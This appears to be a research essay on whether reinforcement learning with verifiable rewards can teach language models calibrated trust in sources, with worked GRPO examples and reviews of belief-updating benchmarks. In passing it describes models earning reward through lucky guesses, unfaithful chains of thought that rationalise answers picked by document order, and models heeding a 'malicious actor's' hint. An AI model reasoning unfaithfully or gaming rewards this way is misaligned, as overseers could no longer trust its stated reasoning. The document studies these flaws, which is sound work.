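# Limits of Verifiable Rewards for Training Calibrated Skepticism in Language Models

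## Calibrated skepticism and training by checked answers

Language models get much of their skill at mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, each attempt is scored, and a training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program scores the attempts by checking their answers, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers also want models to weigh evidence and trust each source about as much as it deserves, but it is much less clear that checked answers can teach this.

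Suppose a training question asks how a fire started in a textile mill in 1911 and includes two documents. The first is a report by a fire inspector who walked through the ruins that week and traced the fire to the boiler room. The second is a memoir written fifty years later by the mill owner's grandson, which blames lightning. The family had an insurance claim that depended on the cause. The answer key reads "boiler room". One model gives that answer because the inspector saw the site and had nothing to gain, while the memoir is late, second-hand and from a family with a stake in the answer. Another model gives it because the inspector's report came first in the prompt, and it would have answered "lightning" if the order were reversed. The checking program compares each answer with the key and gives both models 1 point.

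### Being right and believing well

An epistemic virtue is a stable disposition to form beliefs well, such as weighing evidence fairly or admitting ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, most philosophers who study these dispositions hold that to know something is to believe the truth because of one's intellectual virtue, not by accident. In one of the entry's cases, Mary glances into her living room, sees a man in her husband's chair and concludes that her husband is in the room. The man is actually his brother, who she had no reason to think was in the country, but her husband is dozing in another chair out of her sight. Mary's belief is true and she has decent grounds for it, but the usual verdict is that she does not know her husband is in the room.

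Ernest Sosa, whose work in the early 1980s began the modern movement, compares believing to archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's competence, and apt if it hits because of that competence. Both answers to the mill question are accurate, which is all the checker measures, but only the one that came from weighing the documents is apt.

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave an account that suits machines better because it depends only on what caused a belief. A belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Guesswork, wishful thinking, confused reasoning and hasty generalization all fail this test. The test for reasoning is slightly weaker than the one for perception, because its conclusions need to be mostly true only when its premises are true.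 Goldman calls a belief "well-formed" if every process in its history passes the relevant test.

A well-formed belief can still be false. If the inspector had made a rare mistake, the model that weighed the documents properly would have given the wrong answer and received no reward. An unjustified belief can also be true, even in mathematics, where training by checked answers is most natural. Goldman imagines a man, Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth as a result of utterly confused reasoning. His belief is unjustified, but because it cannot be false, a checker would give him full reward.

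Goldman also raised an objection to his own theory that applies to training models. If a benevolent demon arranged the world so that wishful beliefs usually came true, wishful thinking would be reliable there, but Goldman was unsure whether it would be justified. He offered several replies. One could accept that it is, count only a process's success in surroundings that nobody has arranged to suit it, or judge the process by how it does in the actual world. A set of training questions is also an arranged environment. If its author always happens to list the better source first, choosing the first source is perfectly reliable within that set, and its success no longer even looks like luck. The first reply is of little use to a trainer, because the habit has to work on questions that nobody arranged in its favour.

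A related difficulty is identifying the habit behind a right answer. Goldman conceded that one can describe a process broadly or narrowly, and that its reliability partly depends on the description. The answer "boiler room" might come from a disposition to prefer disinterested eyewitnesses or from a much narrower one to prefer fire inspectors, and a single right answer doesn't show which.

Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), disputes that reliability is what makes knowledge worth having. She points out that a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and by the same reasoning a true belief gains nothing from a reliable source. She looks for the extra value in the credit the knower deserves for reaching the truth, as a person deserves credit for an act, and in the love of truth that motivates the best such acts. For somebody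 who only wanted to know about the mill, the lucky answer may be as good as the reasoned one. But the trainer already had the answer, throws the training answers away, and keeps the model. Reliability therefore matters to the trainer, because the model will have to answer other questions.

The trainer can leave open whether a language model could love the truth, because a definition in terms of dispositions does not require a motive. *The Polite Liar* (2025) takes a similarly practical approach, describing a model trained for epistemic humility as one that would decline to assert what it cannot justify and would cite sources when a claim depends on outside information. The definition does require the dispositions to be stable, however. Mark Alfano has argued, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, that most people's intellectual dispositions shift with irrelevant factors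 such as mood, and so may not count as virtues. The same objection applies to a model that weighs sources well until someone rewords the question.

### Trusting a source as far as it deserves

Calibrated skepticism means doubting each source or claim as much as the evidence about its reliability warrants, and no more. The limit matters because excessive doubt is easy to mistake for care. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, and that this vigilance is opposed to blind trust, not to trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can move among strangers without fear because they keep half an eye on one another's paths, mostly without noticing. Since this vigilance makes trust possible, refusing to trust anyone would not be a stronger form of it.

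Sperber and colleagues argue that a reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both conditions vary with the occasion. Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. The inspector and the grandson differ in both respects, since the inspector saw the ruins and the grandson inherited a stake in the story. Sperber and colleagues also distinguish vigilance towards the source (whom to believe) from vigilance towards the content (what to believe). A reader who knew nothing about the grandson might still doubt a memoir that put a thunderstorm in a week of clear skies. They add that adjusting trust to each topic, audience and circumstance takes a lot of mental effort, and that people often make do with a general impression of trustworthiness.

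*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) applies these distinctions to language models and examines whether a model's trust depends on the quality of the evidence or only on its presentation. The inspector's findings would deserve the same weight if they were clumsily written, and an invented report would deserve none even on official letterhead.

If a source is right nine times in ten on some kind of yes-or-no question, its answer warrants about 90% confidence when one knows nothing else. An answer from a source that is right half the time should not change one's confidence. It is a mistake to dismiss both sources or to treat both as authorities.

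Calibration alone is a weaker property than calibrated skepticism. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If half the disputed claims in a collection are true, a model that assigns 50% to every one of them is perfectly calibrated, even though it has weighed no evidence. The basic RLVR reward ignores confidence, though trainers can add scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. Abstaining from an answer can also show skill. Sosa has argued that suspending judgment on inconclusive evidence shows the competence to recognise that one is not in a position to know. A checker that only marks answers right or wrong counts abstention as a failure.

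### From question to update

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The method modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback by replacing the scoring model, which is trained on people's preferences between answers, with a checking function. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recalls that he and his colleagues first meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The name RLVR is broader because it covers tasks such as programming, where many different solutions are correct and a test, rather than a single stored answer, determines whether a solution is correct.

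Training starts from a question, usually with instructions about format. The model then writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, each containing a chain of thought (the reasoning text) followed by an answer. The rollouts differ because the model draws its words partly at random. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, which requires the reasoning to go between one pair of markers and the answer between another, with no explanation inside the answer.

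Next the checker extracts the answer and tests it. Lambert gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. The model works through the sum and writes 77 in a box. A simple text pattern finds the box, however the model reached its answer, and the program compares the contents with 77 and returns a reward of 1. Any other number would have earned 0. Finally the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make rollouts like the rewarded ones more probable. The cycle then repeats, possibly going over the same questions hundreds or thousands of times.

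*Tulu 3* used a reward of 10 for a correct answer and about 30,000 training prompts. The prompts covered school mathematics, harder mathematics, and instruction-following tasks that a program could check. None of the tasks involved deciding between conflicting witnesses.

The update needs a rule for how hard to push each rollout up or down. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout with the others on the same question:

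$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and "mean" and "std" are the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the group's rewards. The result, $\hat{A}_{i,t}$, is the advantage of token $t$ (a word or piece of a word) in rollout $i$. A positive advantage makes the token more probable in similar circumstances, and a negative one makes it less probable. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $t$, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the reasoning or the answer.

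GRPO and checked answers have separate origins. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with rewards from a learned model. *Tulu 3* used checked answers with an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, which needs an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward as that estimate, so it does not need the network. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, later combined GRPO with checked answers on a large scale.

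Suppose that, of eight rollouts on the mill question, three weigh the documents and answer "boiler room", two pick the first document and give the same answer, and three answer "lightning". The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each of the five correct rollouts gets an advantage of about +0.77, and each of the three wrong ones gets about −1.29. The two rollouts that relied on document order get the same advantage as the three that weighed the documents, and that advantage applies to every sentence of their reasoning.

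When rewards are 0 or 1, the formula gives a correct rollout the advantage $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the fraction of correct rollouts, in the notation of *Token Hidden Reward* (2025). A lone success among eight attempts therefore gets about +2.65, more than three times the advantage in the mill example, whether it came from insight or accident. When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by setting a small minimum for the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The size of the reward hardly matters, because a reward of 10 instead of 1 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten.

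GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself. Neither constraint evaluates how a rollout reached its answer.

### Answers, steps and documents

Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Process supervision rewards or penalises the steps leading to it, and in its simplest form the total reward is the sum of the step scores. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses process supervision. A second model scores each step, the algorithm standardises the scores across the group of rollouts, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and all later ones. Tokens in different parts of a rollout can therefore have different advantages. A step that amounted to "the first document is probably right" could be penalised even if the final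 answer was correct.

Outcome supervision remains popular for good reasons. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) lists its low cost and its objective standard, since nobody has to judge whether an intermediate step was good. Process rewards give the algorithm more feedback, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they are harder to collect, and easier for a model to exploit if the scoring is badly specified. The mill example shows the drawback of outcome supervision, which *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) states in general terms: a reward for the answer carries no information about whether the reasoning supports that answer.

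Grounding and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Grounding is the degree to which the documents supplied or cited support an answer's claims. Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Anyone can check grounding by comparing the answer with the documents, but checking faithfulness requires evidence about the model's internal workings.

"Boiler room" is a grounded answer whichever model gives it, because the inspector's report supports it. Suppose the model that chose by document order justified its answer with a well-written paragraph on the independence of fire inspectors. The answer would still be grounded, but the chain of thought would be unfaithful, because that was not how the model chose. If the model instead wrote "I cannot choose between these, so I will take the first", its chain of thought would be faithful, though its method would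 still be bad. A model that ignored both documents, named a cause that neither mentions, and truthfully explained that it remembered the cause from elsewhere would be faithful but ungrounded.

### Three ways to be paid without weighing anything

Three shortcuts can undermine efforts to train calibrated skepticism with checked answers. The simplest is the lucky guess, a correct answer that the model's evidence or reasoning did not support. It earns full reward because the checker only compares the answer with the key. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) observes that multiple-choice questions make lucky guesses more likely, since a model with flawed reasoning has only a few options to choose from.

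Parametric recall is answering from what the model stored in its weights during training instead of from the supplied evidence. If the model's pretraining text included a local history of the mill, it can answer "boiler room" without using either document, and that answer matches the key as well as a reasoned one would.

Blanket distrust, or discounting all outside information whether or not it is reliable, earns full reward when the documents are misleading. If the only document is the grandson's memoir and the question is whether lightning started the fire, a model that rejects every claim will answer "no" and be marked correct. Someone who sets out to teach skepticism will naturally write many questions like this.

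## Measuring how a model weighs evidence

A trainer cannot tell from a model's accuracy whether it has learned calibrated skepticism. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models short scenarios in which two sources disagree. When a trusted record settled the dispute, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both answered correctly every time. The researchers then removed the record and swapped the two sources' accuracy histories. GPT-6 Sol always switched to the source that now had the better history, but the swap did not change how often Qwen3.8-27B chose each source.

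Experimenters can instead measure how a model's belief changes. They ask a question and record the model's answer or probability (the prior), then present a claim, name its source, ask again and record the revised belief (the posterior). *BayesBench* (2026) tracks seven open-weight models' beliefs this way over many turns, and reports departures from rational updating that measuring accuracy only on the last turn can miss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models updating within a prompt generally violate Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

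The way a model is asked for its beliefs affects the result. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked for priors and posteriors in separate calls so that the model could not see its earlier answer. Across 15 model configurations, beliefs moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller when the new information began with "Someone said that". But models asked for a single probability often answered 0% or 100%, and a belief at 100% cannot rise. Asking for five weighted estimates made such answers rarer, though it also reduced the measured movement in most configurations. Jhang's data include only the direction in which each belief should move, so we cannot tell from them whether it moved far enough.

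### What a source's word is worth

Take the mill fire again, and let lightning and the boiler room be the only possible causes. Before reading anything, a model gives lightning a probability of 0.70. A source then names the boiler room. If the source is right with probability $r$, whichever cause is the true one, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of lightning:

$$P(\text{lightning} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.70\,(1-r)}{0.70\,(1-r) + 0.30\,r}$$

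The numerator is the probability that lightning caused the fire and the source was wrong. The denominator adds the probability that the boiler room caused the fire and the source was right. For a source that is right 80% of the time, the result is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 0.37. The table compares the correct belief with the beliefs of two models that weigh evidence incorrectly.

| How often the source is right | Correct belief in lightning | Model that ignores every source | Model that trusts every source at 80% |
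|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Each bad habit gives the correct belief in one row, so a test that used only one kind of source could give either model a perfect score. The last row is the least intuitive, because a source that is wrong four times in five is still informative. When it points to the boiler room, that is good evidence of lightning.

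Researchers often measure updates in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, because on that scale a report has the same effect whatever the prior. Here the report lowers the log-odds of lightning by $\log(r/(1-r))$, which is 1.39 for the 80% source, 0.41 for the 60% source and 0 for the coin-flipper.

In practice nobody knows $r$ exactly. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the correct belief when the model sees only a source's track record. If every value of $r$ was equally likely beforehand, a source with $c$ correct and $w$ incorrect reports will be right next time with probability $(c+1)/(c+w+2)$. A source with four correct reports out of five therefore counts as 71% reliable, and belief in lightning should fall only to 0.48.

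A test that presents one claim from one source can't reveal whether a model mistakes repeated reports for new evidence. A second, independent 80% source that also named the boiler room would bring the belief down to 0.13, but a newspaper that repeated the first source should leave it at 0.37. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the correct probabilities for invented cases, then gave them a single observation followed by eight further reports of it, each identified in the prompt as a repeat. The models' beliefs drifted by about one unit of log-odds, enough to turn 0.37 into 0.18. Extra training that penalised this drift cut it by about 90%.

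### Ratings of real news outlets

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) presents Learn2Discern, the largest test with real sources, which is built on three axioms. A model should update more when the source is more reliable, update more when the claim would bring it closer to the truth, and keep a correct first answer when a claim conflicts with it. In a survey of 299 American users of language models, most agreed with each axiom and said they would trust a model less if it broke it.

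Every question has a numerical answer, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. Let $T$ be the true answer, $P_1$ the model's first answer, $C$ the claim and $P_2$ the revised answer. The size of the update is $\Delta = |P_1 - P_2|$, and the improvement on offer is $I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$, which is positive when the claim is closer to the truth than the model was. The three measures are then:

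$$\text{source discernment} = \rho(\Delta, S), \qquad \text{truth discernment} = \rho(\Delta, I)$$

$$\text{correct defense} = 1 - P(P_2 \neq P_1 \mid P_1 = T,\ C \neq T)$$

Here $S$ is the source's reliability rating and $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two rankings are unrelated.

To make the claims, Ashkinaze and colleagues multiplied the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They attributed each claim to one of 132 news sites, chosen in equal numbers from three levels of popularity and two of reliability. The model read that the site "said the answer is" the claimed number, then gave a new answer. The experiment covered 13 models and about 670,000 trials.

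Source discernment was close to zero in every model, ranging from 0.019 to 0.06. When two outlets of different reliability made the same claim, the more reliable one produced the larger update 51% or 52% of the time. Popularity mattered about twice as much as reliability, but both correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5, the newest model in the test. Across all trials, models that started out wrong moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it. Larger and newer models did better on truth discernment and correct defense, but not on source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model notice an implausible number, whereas judging an outlet takes specific knowledge that training may not supply.

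Lack of information about the outlets explains only part of the failure. When prompted to rate each outlet before updating, models gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. The correlation between update size and published reliability then rose to 0.089, and the correlation between update size and the model's own ratings was 0.46. So the models had some information about the outlets' reliability but made limited use of it, even just after writing it down.

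Other prompts improved only some measures. Asking the model to first check its original answer improved correct defense, and step-by-step reasoning improved the two measures of truth discernment. Telling the model to combine old and new evidence using Bayesian reasoning improved source discernment, but it also made models update too much and abandon more correct answers.

The third axiom conflicts with Bayes' rule. A model that is 70% sure of lightning should drop to 37% when a source that is right 80% of the time names the boiler room, even if lightning is the correct answer. Correct defense counts that drop as a failure, while a model that ignored every claim would get a perfect score. The source measure is also flawed, because $\Delta$ ignores direction, so a move away from a claim scores the same as an equal move towards it.

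The measurement also depends on who decides which outlets are reliable. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a score that combines several published sets of ratings, and they find it reassuring that those sets broadly agree. However, raters with similar standards could share the same mistakes, and a critic who thinks the raters are biased would not fault a model for disregarding them. A single score per outlet also ignores subject matter. As Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge, a website about drugs deserves more trust on drugs than on films, but nobody has large-scale ratings by subject.

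Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, call the trustworthiness of a source subjective and context-dependent. They partly avoid disagreement over which sources to trust by choosing extremes, such as an encyclopedia and a fan-fiction site. The models they tested could say which sources were better, but when the only relevant document was fiction or an anonymous rant, every model repeated the document's figures more than 35% of the time, despite instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources.

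### Stating the source's reliability

An experimenter can bypass the raters by telling the model how reliable the source is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with four-option questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style test. The prompt described an adviser who is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options. A recommendation of option X then has probability $r$ if X is correct and $(1-r)/3$ if it is not, so the log-odds of X should rise by:

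$$\Delta_{\text{Bayes}}(r) = \log\left(\frac{3r}{1-r}\right)$$

The correct shift is zero at 25%, where the adviser is guessing, and negative below that. Guo and colleagues compared the correct shift with the behaviour of two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They sampled at least 200 rollouts for each question with and without the advice, and counted how often the model chose the recommended option.

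When the adviser's declared accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the shift in log-odds towards the recommended answer should have grown by 5.89. It grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. If an answer started at 50%, the correct increase would raise its probability to 99.7%, while the observed increases would raise it to 81% in Qwen and 60% in Gemma. Both models also moved towards the advice when the adviser was guessing, and even when the prompt said the adviser was never right. They could respond to a plain negative such as "the answer is not (X)", which made them choose X less often, but advice from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the recommended answer by about 0.44.

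Guo and colleagues showed how training could produce this pattern. On an artificial task, they gave a tiny model the same reward for choosing the hinted answer whether the hint came from an informative source or a worthless one. The model learned to follow both, though it followed the informative source more. This does not prove that Qwen and Gemma acquired the habit in the same way. The experiment also does not separate belief from obedience, since models treated the malicious suggestion as an instruction in some chains of thought. Results from models of this size may also generalize poorly to larger ones.

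The swap test by Zhang and colleagues includes much stronger models. Five proprietary or very large models could almost always identify the source with the better history, but their responses to exchanging the histories varied widely. The share of choices for one side changed by 100 percentage points in GPT-6 Sol, 88 in Kimi K2.6, 73 in Grok 4.3, 33 in Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 responded much more to whether reports rested on independent evidence, which had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol. When the researchers gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models an explicit principle for weighing sources, sensitivity to the histories rose by 39 and 47 points, while accuracy in the cases with a trusted record stayed at 100%.

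But this test records only which source a model picks, not how confident the model is in it. A model that always picks the source with the better history scores 100 points whether that history is slightly or overwhelmingly better. The test can therefore detect when a model ignores a source's record, but not when it trusts that record too much.

In a game from *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), a participant draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports its colour. The model must work out which urn the chip came from and estimate how reliable the participant is. Reports are true 80% of the time, but the model is not told this. Only the description of the participant varies. A model that estimates the reliability at one half is treating the report as uninformative, like the coin-flipper's in the mill example.

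Models often chose exactly one half and explained that they were being impartial. In the most extreme of ten configurations, they did so for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When they did make an estimate, they trusted the Black participants slightly more. Arnold and colleagues separate the two effects with a formula for the average trust a person receives:

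$$\text{average trust} = d - \pi\left(d - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the average reliability when the model makes an estimate and $\pi$ is the share of cases in which it declines. If $d$ were 0.80 for both groups, these rates would give average trust of 0.66 and 0.77, yet an audit that left out the refusals would show no difference. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the refusals. Feedback worked better than the warning. When the game ran for twelve rounds, with the truth revealed and the model's trust scored after each round, the gap fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of five configurations. The models learned this within the prompt, with no change to their weights.

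### Impossible statistics

A source can also look more reliable than it is. *Trust, but Don't Verify* tests this with workplace message threads in which four sources give conflicting estimates. One source, an analyst, sometimes supports her figure with sound methods and valid statistics, and sometimes describes the same methods but reports statistics that could not be true. In one thread she reports a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400 people, when an interval that narrow would take a sample in the millions.

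Pradhan and Goley, who ran the experiment, measure the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources that take a position. A score of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 that it followed the analyst. In one example the others put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%, with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its chain of thought, then settled on an estimate between 52% and 55%, an SPI of 0.8 to 0.9.

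All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they were shown the analyst's claim alone and asked to review its statistics. They did worse on subtler errors. None caught an impossible p-value in a marketing study more than 23% of the time, so they may have failed to discount it in a thread because they didn't recognize the error. The interval is more informative because the models could recognize that error but seldom used that knowledge in a thread. Across all three subjects, when the analyst was the only dissenter, adding impossible statistics to a sound method increased the analyst's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

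Pradhan and Goley then tried prompts that told models to check the numbers, including a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. They describe the result as blanket skepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. Their figures for the checklist are more encouraging. The SPI of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28 with impossible statistics but only from 0.68 to 0.50 with valid ones, and the gap between the two grew in all six models. However, writing such a checklist requires already knowing the flaws.

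The SPI can show that a model treats good and bad statistics alike, but not how much weight the good ones should get. An analyst with a sound study should have some influence even when three colleagues disagree, and the experiment has no Bayesian answer to compare with 0.68 to judge whether it is too much.

### Equal answers, unequal weight

A model's posterior probability, even when correct, doesn't show how much new evidence would change it. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and sees one head in two tosses should give heads a probability of 0.5, and so should someone who sees twenty heads in forty. After one more head, the first person should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief is equivalent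 to.

To measure weight, they give a model evidence about a coin, add $m$ new tosses and ask for an estimate. Repeating this with different proportions of heads in the old and new evidence lets them fit:

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\kappa$ are the proportions of heads in the old and new evidence, $a$ and $S$ are their effects on the estimate, $c$ is a constant, and $w$ is the weight. An ideal reasoner who had seen 64 tosses and then 16 more would count the old set four times as much as the new set, so $w = 16 \times 4 = 64$.

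Li and colleagues presented 64 coin tosses to nine open-weight models, either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary of the totals. Both contain the same evidence, so a model should give each the weight of 64 tosses. The models gave the record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary the weight of 9 to 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. For a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues picked cases in which the record and the summary had led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far with the summary as with the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far with the record as with the summary.

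Written reasoning largely solved the problem. Three models that wrote out the old totals and added the new ones gave both forms a weight of 58 to 67, although when they miscounted, they used the wrong totals. Li and colleagues infer that models do not store the amount of evidence behind an answer and have to recover it from the text each time. Coin tosses are an easy case, though, because the evidence, unlike an inspector's report or a family memoir, reduces to two totals that a model can write down.

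### Predictable changes of mind

All of these tests need a correct answer or a known reliability, but the martingale test needs neither, so it can be used on the many real questions that lack both. It relies on the principle that rational people cannot predict how new evidence will change their beliefs on average, because they would already have made the change. Take the model that assigns lightning a probability of 0.70 and is about to receive a report from a source that is right 80% of the time. By the model's own probabilities, the source has a 0.62 chance of naming lightning, which would raise the model's probability to 0.90, and a 0.38 chance of naming the boiler room, which would lower it to 0.37. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 0.70, the same as the starting probability.

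He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test for confirmation bias. They collected a model's beliefs before and after reasoning on many questions and fitted a line:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise further and beliefs that start low tend to fall, as happens when someone reads everything as support for what they already think.

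The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject that used chain-of-thought reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for reviews of scientific papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. A score of 0.037 means that a forecast which starts 50 points higher than another drifts upwards by about 2 points more at each step of reasoning. Forecasts were less accurate where the score was further from zero. Oddly, all three negative scores came from a prompt that told models to stick to their prior beliefs, which should have made them more entrenched.

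A positive score can also come from overly timid first answers rather than confirmation bias. If a model says 0.6 for events that happen 80% of the time, sound reasoning will move its answers further from 0.5, which looks like confirmation bias. The link with worse forecasts counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. *DERELAB* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on updates that agree with its current belief with its accuracy on updates that go against it. Timid answers are less likely to distort this measure, but it requires an answer key.

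Measurement error biases the score in the opposite direction. He and colleagues had a second model read the reasoning and assign a number to each belief. If the number for the prior is too high by chance, the measured change will be too low, making even a rational reasoner seem to overreact. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, which tested five frontier models on choosing laboratory experiments, and still found that the models overreacted to new results. Both findings may be right, because He and colleagues studied models that reasoned without receiving new evidence. A model could hold too firmly to its beliefs while reasoning, yet change them too much when it receives new data.

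The Martingale Score also does not measure trust directly. In the formal model of *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), trust in a source affects the size of the bias but not its form. A model that distrusts every source and never updates its beliefs has a $\Delta b$ of zero on every question, so it gets a perfect score of zero. To detect this blanket distrust, experimenters need a source whose reliability they know.

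## What a right-or-wrong reward favours

A trainer who can measure how a model weighs evidence still has to decide what to reward. The simplest option is to give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a harder question about the mill is how many people worked there in 1910. A payroll ledger, a factory inspector's return and a union pamphlet give three different figures, and the answer key uses the ledger's. Of eight rollouts, one compares how each source counted workers and chooses the ledger's figure. Another chooses the same figure only because it lies between the other two. A third compares the sources as carefully as the first but chooses the inspector's return, which is usually the better kind of record but here contains a copying error. The other five repeat the pamphlet's figure.

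Two of the eight rollouts are correct, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The lucky rollout, which picked the middle figure, again gets as much as the careful one that was right. But the careful rollout that trusted the inspector gets −0.58, the same as the five that repeated the pamphlet. Careful weighing gets a total of +1.15 from two rollouts, while picking the middle figure gets +1.73 from one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. That would shrink the advantages to +0.75 and −0.25, but picking the middle figure would still get more than careful weighing.

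A single group proves little, because picking the middle figure will fail on most other questions. The best argument for outcome rewards is that they still favour skill once luck averages out over thousands of questions.

### When sound reasoning pays

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this argument into a theorem. They call a chain of thought correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a rollout with sound reasoning reaches the right answer, $\beta$ the same probability for unsound reasoning, and $p$ the share of rollouts that reason soundly. The average reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. In a large group, the expected advantages are:

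$$E[\hat{A} \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[\hat{A} \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more likely even though the checker never evaluates it. This result depends on sound reasoning reaching correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Wen and colleagues assume that this usually holds because pretraining gives models strong logical habits.

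The size of the gap matters as well as its direction. The table gives the expected advantages when half the rollouts reason soundly.

| Sound reasoning is right | Unsound reasoning is right | Expected advantage, sound | Expected advantage, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | +0.70 | −0.70 |
| 75% | 60% | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 95% | −0.17 | +0.17 |

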